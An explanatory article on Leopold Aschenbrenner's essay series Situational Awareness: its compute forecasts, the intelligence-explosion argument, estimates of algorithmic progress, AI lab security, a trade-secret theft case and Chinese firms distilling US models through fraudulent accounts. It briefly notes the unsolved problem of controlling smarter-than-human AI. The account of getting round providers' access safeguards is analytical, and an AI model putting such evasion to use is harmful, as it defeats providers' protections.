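# Leads, the intelligence explosion and "the free world must prevail" in Situational Awareness

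## What the essay series argues, and the units it counts in

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* (2024) is a 165-page series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It argues that AI systems will soon be able to do AI research themselves, that progress will then speed up sharply, and that whoever is ahead at that point will gain a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States and its allies need a lead large enough to allow some caution. He says he drew only on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

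### The author and the reception

At OpenAI, Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans would follow human intentions. The company dismissed him in April 2024. Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024), a set of university course slides, attributes the dismissal to allegations that he had leaked sensitive documents. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a retrospective on the series, gives his own account, which is that he was dismissed after sending OpenAI's board a memo on security. OpenAI has not commented publicly on the specifics. The dismissal has some relevance to the essays because poor security at the AI labs is one of his main complaints in them.

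In July 2024 he launched an investment fund with the same name as the series. Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, reported that the fund's assets peaked at $45 billion in July 2026 and fell to around $10 billion later that month, as semiconductor shares dropped and lenders demanded more collateral. By November the fund managed more than $10 billion, mostly in private holdings, with an estimated $5 billion in the AI company Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. Aschenbrenner therefore stands to gain if other investors adopt his view of AI.

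Son writes that the series became "required reading in Silicon Valley". Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, a summary written when the series came out, valued it as a synthesis of what senior people there were already telling each other. It added that most experts did not expect the language models of the day to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Kannegieter (2024), writing in the national-security publication Lawfare, judged that the claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, a review in the technology and society journal The New Atlantis, found the essays convincing but still considered it quite possible that their author was wrong.

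The series' reach in Washington is harder to document. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security problems that a national project to build superintelligence would face, links to the series in its notes, alongside a post by Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, and the US-China commission's 2024 report to Congress. By March 2025 the idea of a government-backed "Manhattan Project" for AGI, which the series predicts, had attracted well-known opponents. Nusca (2025), in *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI*, reported that they included former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. It is difficult to say how much of that debate goes back to Aschenbrenner.

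### Orders of magnitude and effective compute

The opening essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, forecasts by what Aschenbrenner calls "counting the OOMs". An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold increase is two OOMs and a threefold increase is roughly half of one. Multiplying factors means adding their OOMs, which makes it easy to combine different sources of progress in one total.

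Situational Awareness counts orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. Suppose a lab trains a model on 10,000 chips. A year later it has about 32,000 chips of the same kind, an increase of 0.5 OOM. Its researchers have also found methods that reach the same performance with 3.2 times less computing, which adds another 0.5 OOM. Because 3.2 times 3.2 is about 10, the new training run is worth as much as a run on 100,000 chips with the old methods, and effective compute has grown by one OOM.

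These are also the rates in his baseline trend. According to the research group Epoch AI, the computing power used to train the leading models has grown by about 0.5 OOM a year for a decade and a half, mainly because companies spent more and chips became more specialised. For algorithms, the best data come from image recognition, where efficiency improved by about 0.5 OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI's estimate for language models is similar but less certain, and the leading labs have stopped publishing their own efficiency gains.

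Aschenbrenner relates OOMs to ability by comparing GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He counts 4.5 to 6 OOMs of effective compute between the two. For the four years after GPT-4, up to the end of 2027, he expects 2 to 3 OOMs from computing power and 1 to 3 from algorithms, with a best guess of about 5 in total. That is a 100,000-fold increase, so if GPT-4 took three months to train, a lab could train its equal in about a minute. His best guess is somewhat above the trend of one OOM a year, which would give four. He seems to get the fifth from the upper end of his range for computing power, which assumes a cluster of chips costing $100 billion or more.

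Effective compute leaves out a third source of progress, which Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling. This means removing a limitation that keeps a model from using abilities it already has. For example, letting a model work through a mathematics problem step by step, instead of answering at once, can help more than a tenfold increase in effective compute. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that further training, tools and supporting software raised the same underlying GPT-4 model's score on a set of practical tasks from 5% to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner admits that these gains are hard to place on the same scale as the other two, but he thinks they are about as large.

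He expected the biggest future gain to come from giving models more time to think. In mid-2024 a model could coherently use a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, which he equated to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months of work. Researchers studying the board game Hex had found that about 1.2 OOMs of extra computing during play could replace one OOM of training. If language models behaved similarly, he reasoned, four OOMs of extra thinking might be worth about three OOMs of training. Longer thinking, together with access to a computer and the background knowledge of a new employee, would turn the chatbot into something like a remote co-worker.

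Aschenbrenner expects the trend to slow eventually, because spending on clusters will approach the limit of what the economy can afford, specialised chips are largely a one-time gain, and the easier algorithmic discoveries will run out. He therefore thinks AGI will probably arrive during this period of fast growth, and may be a long way off if it doesn't. He also sees "a very real chance" of a stall, because the labs were running out of internet text to train on.

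### The argument in six steps

When Aschenbrenner announced *Situational Awareness*, he presented each essay as complete in itself, so the full argument has to be assembled from several of them. Most of it comes from the second essay, "From AGI to Superintelligence", and the essay on international competition, "The Free World Must Prevail".

1. American labs lead, through algorithms and computing power. They have much of the key talent and have made the recent breakthroughs. Aschenbrenner expects their algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished methods that make AI markedly more efficient or capable, to be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger within a few years. He does not count China out, since it can make adequate chips and can build power plants faster than the United States.

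2. The labs keep this lead only if they secure it. Spies could take the algorithmic secrets and match American models with Chinese computing power. They could also take the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and then China would not need to train its own.

3. Around 2027 or 2028, AI automates AI research. An automated AI researcher is a system that can do the whole job of a human one: read the literature, think of experiments, run them and interpret the results. All of this happens on a computer, so it does not have to wait for robots or laboratories. In a slower version of the forecast, AI makes research 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026 or 2027 and at least three times faster a year later, with full automation in 2028 or 2029.

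4. Progress then runs at least ten times faster. With the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers at work, a decade of algorithmic progress fits into a year or less. At the trend rate of 0.5 OOM a year, a decade amounts to five OOMs, or another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner calls this an intelligence explosion. It ends in superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. He discusses several possible bottlenecks, of which he takes the shortage of computing power for experiments most seriously, and expects them to slow the process without stopping it.

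5. A lead of one to three years becomes militarily decisive. The leader sets its superintelligence to work on weapons and passes through decades of military technology before the follower can start. Aschenbrenner compares the result to the coalition's defeat of Iraq in the Gulf War. If the intelligence explosion is very fast, he thinks a few months could be enough.

6. Democracies must therefore lead, and must spend part of the lead on safety. Aschenbrenner regards control over AI systems smarter than their makers as an unsolved but solvable problem. A "healthy lead" of about two years would allow the leader to pause for, say, six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or to move much of its computing power to safety research. With a lead of two months, he expects that it would do neither.

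### Forecasts and recommendations

The first five steps are claims about what is or will be true. Step 6 is advice, and it needs the further premise that it would be much worse for the Chinese Communist Party to hold such power than for the United States and its allies to hold it.

The essays do not always separate forecasts from recommendations. In *IV. The Project* Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, and he calls this "not normative, but descriptive". But much of the essay argues that a government project is the only sane option. Other forecasts are conditional. He expects Chinese theft of AGI secrets "on the current course", so the forecast would not have been wrong if the labs had taken his advice and no theft had followed. The table separates the two on the main subjects.

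| Subject | What Aschenbrenner expects | What he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Lab security | Without a rapid change, key AGI breakthroughs leak to China within 12 to 24 months of June 2024 | Lock down the labs, with help from US intelligence agencies |
| Data centres | Companies invest trillions of dollars by 2030, and US electricity production grows by tens of per cent | Build the clusters in the United States, and not in dictatorships |
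| Government | A national AGI project starts by 2027 or 2028, and the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily | Put superintelligence under the government's chain of command |
| China | The government mounts an all-out effort once it sees what is at stake | Keep a healthy lead, then offer China a deal once the outcome is clear |
| Safety | The intelligence explosion brings extreme risks and very little time for decisions | Use part of the lead to slow down or to do more safety research |

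Three retrospectives, Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026), *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that, of Aschenbrenner's forecasts that had dates, those about technology and investment had mostly held up while the political ones lagged. Harris and the *Scorecard* also counted against him the success of open-weight models, which anyone may download and which he had expected to struggle. In June 2026 the *Scorecard* still listed AGI by 2027 as open. Anthropic's model Claude carried out the substantive analysis for Harris and helped to research and draft the *Scorecard*, whose author estimates that more than 30% of its text is probably AI-generated.

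## How much compute an algorithmic secret is worth

Aschenbrenner expects American algorithmic secrets to be worth as much as a cluster 10 to 100 times bigger. He estimated in Situational Awareness that US export controls on AI chips raise computing costs for Chinese labs perhaps threefold. If he is right about the secrets, they matter far more than the export controls.

The essays do not show how he arrived at 10 to 100, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct. He puts algorithmic progress at 0.5 OOM a year, and he expects American labs to be "years ahead" if they can keep their methods secret. A two-year lead would be 2 × 0.5 = 1 OOM, or a factor of 10, and a four-year lead would be 4 × 0.5 = 2 OOMs, or a factor of 100.

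This assumes that the follower makes no algorithmic progress. If Chinese labs find or pick up improvements at half the American rate, the advantage grows by only 0.25 OOM a year. It reaches a factor of about 3 after two years, 10 after four and 100 after eight.

Aschenbrenner also thinks secrets will matter for a reason that is not captured by this multiplication. He expected that once the labs hit the "data wall", the point where new text runs out, only a new training method would produce a better model. A lab without that method could not make up for it, even by buying far more chips.

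### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

The basic method is to fix a score and track how much computing power it takes to reach it each year. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Such direct comparisons are rare, because developers seldom train a new model just to match an old one. The best-known estimate is therefore statistical. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. For each one they had the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model, N), the amount of training text (D) and the error in predicting the next word (L). They fitted a formula of this kind, in which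 A, B, α and β are constants:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

Bigger models and more text both reduce the error, but newer models also made smaller errors than older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Ho and colleagues accounted for this by counting each parameter and each word as worth a fixed percentage more every year. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the computing power needed falls about 2.8-fold (2^1.5) a year, or 0.45 OOMs, close to Aschenbrenner's 0.5.

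The calculation assumes that all labs have equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that this could bias the result, because the amount of computing power a lab uses may depend on how good its methods are. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by one of the researchers behind the estimate, accepts that true growth could be up to nine times slower than estimated. The same assumption means the estimate cannot show how much a lab gains by keeping an algorithm secret.

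Later work has produced both higher and lower rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into a single scale of ability and, with its main method, found a rate of about sixfold a year. The best guess in the Epoch AI review is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. That estimate is meant to include the training that follows pretraining, the initial phase on text.

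Experiments give lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, and measured a 1.57-fold gain per year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, rebuilt older designs at small scale, extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, and found a 2.1-fold gain per year. The table applies each rate to a leader whose follower makes no progress.

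| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Advantage after two years | Advantage after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 2.5× | 6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 4× | 19× |
| Cunningham and colleagues (matching GPT-2) | 2.5× | 6.5× | 42× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8× | 8× | 64× |
| Situational Awareness | 3.2× | 10× | 100× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 36× | 1,300× |
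| Epoch AI | 10× | 100× | 10,000× |

Aschenbrenner's range falls within the available estimates, but they vary too widely to confirm it. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that they still differed by an order of magnitude. Even estimates that agree can mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates of three- to fourfold a year have little to do with each other, because two concern the cost of training models and the third concerns the cost of running them.

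### Better data and bigger clusters

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2. Epoch AI notes that the two designs do not look different enough to account for such a large gain.

Better training data is part of the explanation. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues this, and Patel and Han's experiment supports it. At their largest computing budget, better text collections contributed a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7-fold from better model designs. This affects the value of a secret because a formula, which a spy can memorise, is easier to pass on than a carefully filtered collection of text, which a rival has to copy or rebuild.

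The value of an algorithmic improvement also depends on scale. The trend Ho and colleagues found in 2024 implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular inventions by removing them from small models and measuring the loss. They could account for less than 10-fold, and for less than 100-fold after adding published estimates for inventions they had not tested.

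Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer, on which today's leading language models rely, with its predecessor, the LSTM, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with computing power. It was about 8-fold in small training runs, and they extrapolated that it would be about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text made up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain they could reconstruct.

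A secret of this kind is therefore worth less to a follower with a small cluster. If the transformer had been a secret, a thief with a 2017 computing budget would have gained a factor of 77 from it, while a thief with a 2023 budget would have gained a factor of 352.

The usual assumption is that capability C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose a deliberately extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A and T are both 100 for the leader and 10 for the follower. If the follower steals the leader's algorithms, its capability under the usual formula rises from 10 × 10 = 100 to 100 × 10 = 1,000. Under the extreme formula, its capability stays at 100, and the stolen algorithms don't help until it has more chips.

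The truth is probably somewhere in between. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million parameters, and their figures for 2023 are extrapolated about five OOMs beyond their measurements. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that labs may have found methods suited to large clusters simply because their clusters were growing. Researchers short of chips have more reason to look for methods that work well with few, and export controls have put Chinese labs in that position. Still, to the extent that algorithmic gains depend on scale, stolen algorithms are a poorer substitute for chips than Aschenbrenner's comparison suggests.

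### Whether labs and countries diverged

Aschenbrenner thought open models were still fairly good in 2024 because labs had published nearly everything until a couple of years before. The leading labs had since stopped publishing, so he expected "far more divergence" between labs, between countries, and between open and closed models.

The most direct test is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which compares the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. The paper estimates how much training compute, release date and the developer's own methods each contributed to each model's score.

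Companies do seem to have algorithmic secrets. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less computing power than others for the same result. At the frontier, however, training compute explained 80–90% of performance. Microsoft, which is known for small, efficient models such as Phi but was not leading the field, had the largest estimated advantage.

The study's estimate of shared progress is even harder to reconcile with the forecast. Across the whole field, the computing power needed for a given score fell 7.5-fold between the study's first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart. Shared progress therefore ran at roughly 0.5 OOM a year, as fast as Aschenbrenner's entire trend, at a time when he said the leading labs had stopped publishing.

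The study treats each company's advantage as constant, so it would leave most of the effect of a late breakthrough at one lab unexplained. But the leading labs showed little sign of diverging later in 2025 either. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 tests, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. The best model was therefore four or five months of progress ahead of the tenth.

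Aschenbrenner made the forecast conditional on the secrets not leaking. Theft could explain why the gaps stayed small, and so could distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a US Senate committee that distillation clearly helps Chinese labs but that several other factors matter at least as much. She called Chinese AI scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative" and warned against assuming that their advances come only from theft.

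Divergence is also still possible. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that leading companies may keep some innovations to themselves, which would make it harder for smaller developers to catch up. It predicts that smaller developers will still catch up in the long run, as long as the field keeps sharing some progress.

### The data wall and DeepSeek's R1

The new way of training that Aschenbrenner expected arrived within months. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training strengthens whatever led to a good result. The model generates the attempts itself, so the method does not depend on finding more text on the internet.

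According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came only from reinforcement learning and other post-training. Over the same period, simply scaling up pretraining seemed to lose its appeal. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the headlines declaring scaling dead and the disappointment with the very large GPT-4.5.

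Aschenbrenner was therefore right about where the next gains would come from. It is less clear that the labs had reached a limit in pretraining. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI had problems with pretraining and has since fixed them. Patel and Han see no particular reason to think that synthetic data (text that models produce) has stopped helping, although they did not test this. The shortage of text remains a concern, and *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026) warns that the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of a model for each word, makes it worse.

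Epoch AI lists an estimate that the reasoning method improved early reasoning models' scores on some mathematics and science tests about as much as 10 times the training compute would have. By that estimate, this one method was enough to reach the lower end of Aschenbrenner's range.

It was not a secret for long. On 20 January 2025, four months after the o1 preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to o1, and published its weights and a paper on the method. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek took its existing model V3, gave it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and rewarded it when an automatic check found the answer correct. R1-Zero learned to reason at length and go back over its own work, even though it had no human-written examples of reasoning to imitate at this stage.

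OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's outputs. A Chinese AI engineer replies in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* that DeepSeek could have reached R1-Zero's level without those outputs, by building on open research and code. The engineer is not neutral, but the claim is plausible because R1-Zero's reward came from checking its answers, not from resembling another model. DeepSeek did get an important clue from OpenAI, which had announced that o1 learned by reinforcement learning, so competitors knew that the approach worked. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner had also publicly named reinforcement learning as a candidate for the next breakthrough.

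A factor of 10 that lasts four months is worth much less than one that lasts for years. To get the 100-fold advantage, American labs would need to make several discoveries of this size, or a great many smaller ones, and keep nearly all of them from being found elsewhere.

Chinese labs have published much research since 2024, when Aschenbrenner credited the recent breakthroughs to Western labs. In 2025 Moonshot AI described how to keep Muon, a more efficient training procedure, stable in a very large model, and DeepSeek released a form of attention that saves computing power on long texts by focusing on the most relevant parts. Millidge also counts DeepSeek's earlier multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while running, among the bigger recent changes in model design. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) observes that China is promoting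 open-weight models, while the larger American companies generally do not release their models' weights.

These are mostly efficiency gains, and the first prominent reasoning model was still American. But R1 is strong evidence against the idea that China would be stuck at the data wall without stolen breakthroughs.

### Tacit knowledge

Another objection is that secrets are hard to steal because much of what makes a lab good is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot easily write down. An experienced engineer may know why a huge training run has become unstable, or which promising idea will fail in a larger model. If most of the American advantage is knowledge of this kind, a stolen document gives a rival only part of it.

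Recipes alone do not always seem to be enough to train a model successfully. When Patel and Han reimplemented the published design of GPT-3, training became unstable on one of the text collections. They also think that better model designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit their efficiency figures do not capture. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to train larger transformers with an older procedure on more than 128 examples at a time, although other researchers had found settings that made the older procedure almost match newer ones. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI says that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Learning which ideas hold up at large scale takes experience that is expensive to get.

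Aschenbrenner does not address this objection directly, but one of his comparisons works as a reply. People at quantitative trading firms told him they could tell a competitor enough in an hour to wipe out their firm's advantage. He thinks many key AI secrets could also be passed on in a short conversation. Rivals can also hire the people who have the skills. He had heard that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had sent recruiting emails to practically everyone named on the paper about Google's Gemini model. RAND, a US research organisation, notes in a report that algorithmic insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, which makes them harder to secure than model weights.

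R1 suggests that Aschenbrenner is at least partly right. DeepSeek already had capable engineers, and once they had the idea, they could make it work. But this is a problem for the other half of his argument, because a capable competitor has a fair chance of working out a secret on its own if the secret is simple enough to pass on in a short conversation.

There are historical examples of both outcomes. Aschenbrenner's example is the wartime German nuclear project. The physicist Enrico Fermi, working in the United States, reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements of how graphite absorbs neutrons. In 1941 Walther Bothe made the same measurement in Heidelberg, got it wrong and concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor. The Germans turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner regards as the decisive mistake. Fermi's result alone would have been enough to correct them, but secrecy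 kept it from them. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had spies in the American project. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the spies probably sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years without them.

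## How secrets and model weights leak, and what keeping them requires

Aschenbrenner feared that spies would carry American AI discoveries to China, as they had once carried American discoveries to the Soviet Union. In Situational Awareness he joked that the labs no longer shared their algorithmic advances with American researchers but did share them with Chinese ones. He wanted the labs to secure their algorithmic secrets immediately and their model weights within a few years.

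Situational Awareness treats protecting algorithmic secrets as more urgent than protecting model weights because the labs were already developing the methods they would use to build AGI. A method that leaks in 2025 can still help a rival in 2027. A stolen copy of GPT-4 would have done little for China without the methods used to build it. The paper still calls for work on weight security to begin in 2024, arguing that it would need new hardware and differently designed data centres.

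Aschenbrenner worried most that China would steal an automated AI researcher's weights just before an intelligence explosion. He argued that China could immediately run copies and start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind, and "any lead the US had would vanish". That is slightly overstated, because China would still need chips to run the weights, and if it had fewer chips than the US, it could run fewer copies. But his safety plan depends on having time to spare, and such a theft would eliminate most or all of that time.

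### Hiring, conversation and theft

According to Aschenbrenner, thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets in 2024, and a Chinese lab could have offered any of them $100 million to join it. His evidence for actual recruiting attempts is second-hand. Leaks through conversation are even harder to document. Experts consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting AI methods (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), thought that an idea as important as the one behind the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The report does not tie this judgement to a known leak.

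The theft of files is easier to prove. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and began taking confidential files in 2022, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him. He avoided immediate detection using only ordinary office software. Aschenbrenner used the case to show how weak security was even at Google, which he thought probably had the best security of any AI lab.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one year in prison, less a day, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000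 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction.

The case supports Aschenbrenner's complaint that a single employee could take thousands of pages. It is weaker evidence of Chinese state espionage, since the court found no proof of a link to the government. The files concerned chips and the hardware and software of Google's AI data centres, which were valuable but not the kind of training breakthrough he had in mind. Still, a stolen secret shrinks the American lead by about as much whether a company or a government takes it, as long as a capable lab ends up with it. A sentence of less than a year is also unlikely to deter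 someone offered $100 million.

### Publication and open weights

Labs have also given away a great deal by publishing their methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had obtained this method before publication could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. The method's inventors, who included researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published it in 2017.

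Products can reveal methods too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the reasoning model as an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer, which fits how quickly DeepSeek followed o1. Better security inside OpenAI would not have hidden the idea, because the company was selling a product built on it.

An open-weight release goes further, because the weights can reveal some of the innovations behind the model. Chinese developers release more of their leading models this way, so open-weight releases probably help American labs at least as much as Chinese ones.

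### Distillation

Distillation is by far the best-documented route. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

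Anthropic's later figures are much larger. The table lists those in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
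| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

DeepSeek's traffic in two weeks of July alone was about 80 times the total that Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Anthropic had earlier told senators that Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Either Alibaba's traffic surged in July or Anthropic missed much of it in its first count.

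OpenAI has made similar accusations. In February it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, Just Security reports. In September it accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). Three US security agencies went further that month in an advisory quoted by CyberScoop, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' AI development strategy. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

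China's Ministry of Commerce called the US allegations about distillation groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that the technique can be legitimate, and distils its own models to make cheaper ones. It objects to the use of fraudulent accounts and the copying of a competitor's product.

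These figures measure how much the companies took, but give little evidence of how much it helped them. Anthropic believes that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it competes with these companies and campaigns for chip export controls. ByteDance provides some evidence against that view. Its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If so, distillation speeds up a developer's progress but isn't necessary for it.

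Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026) suggests that distillation could undercut export controls, because Chinese developers can build on what American models already do. But Anthropic thinks distillation makes the controls more important, since distilling on this scale takes advanced chips.

Aschenbrenner's security chapter does not discuss distillation, and most of what he recommends would not prevent it. Vetting employees and isolating networks do not help against someone who uses the model as a customer. The labs have other defences. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns of use, checks some types of account more strictly and shares information with other labs. In October it said early results showed its newest safeguards cutting the data distillers obtained by 90% to 99%, while blocking fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests.

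A distiller also has to wait until it can use the model. If a lab kept an automated AI researcher for its own use, outsiders would have no answers to collect. Distillation therefore threatens the lead mainly while labs sell access to their best models. It would matter much less in Aschenbrenner's worst case, where labs have the most reason to keep those models in-house.

Aschenbrenner's forecast that key breakthroughs would leak by June 2026 is hard to judge. Ding took his files before the essays came out, distillers obtained model outputs, not methods, and DeepSeek could have worked out its reasoning method from public clues. But successful spying leaves no public record. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom he quotes, assumed in 2024 that China was already downloading the labs' research every night.

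### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what it would take to protect algorithmic insights, their term for the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. In May 2025 they held a workshop in San Francisco with 20 experts on AI and security, ten of whom took part remotely in their own time. The experts judged how feasible each method of attack would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The researchers combined these judgements with interviews and published material to identify 44 attack vectors, or ways of getting at a secret. Most also threaten model weights, but six are specific to insights, mainly because people can communicate insights to each other.

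They then defined five security levels, each meant to stop the matching class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's approximate resources | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic intrusion detection |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for leavers |
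| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments, monitoring for insider threats |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated networks, strict travel rules, review of publications |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Security clearances, no remote work, possibly living on site |

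The experts considered it highly feasible for even the weakest attackers to get secrets through people. Former employees, for example, can pass on what they know without any technical skill. The experts worried most about people who give something away by accident, in conversation or in a conference talk. These are the opinions of 20 people, and the study does not count actual leaks, but they largely agree with Aschenbrenner, who wrote that a spy could learn the labs' secrets by going to parties in San Francisco.

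The first two levels impose little burden, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already have the measures in place. Level 3 brings noticeable constraints but probably still suits an ordinary company. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a lab works. At level 4, researchers could work remotely only from approved locations and would have to report certain relationships. At level 5, nobody with access to one of the most sensitive compartments could work in another. This is a particular problem for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts largely agreed that these measures were burdensome and that strong security required them, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the burden.

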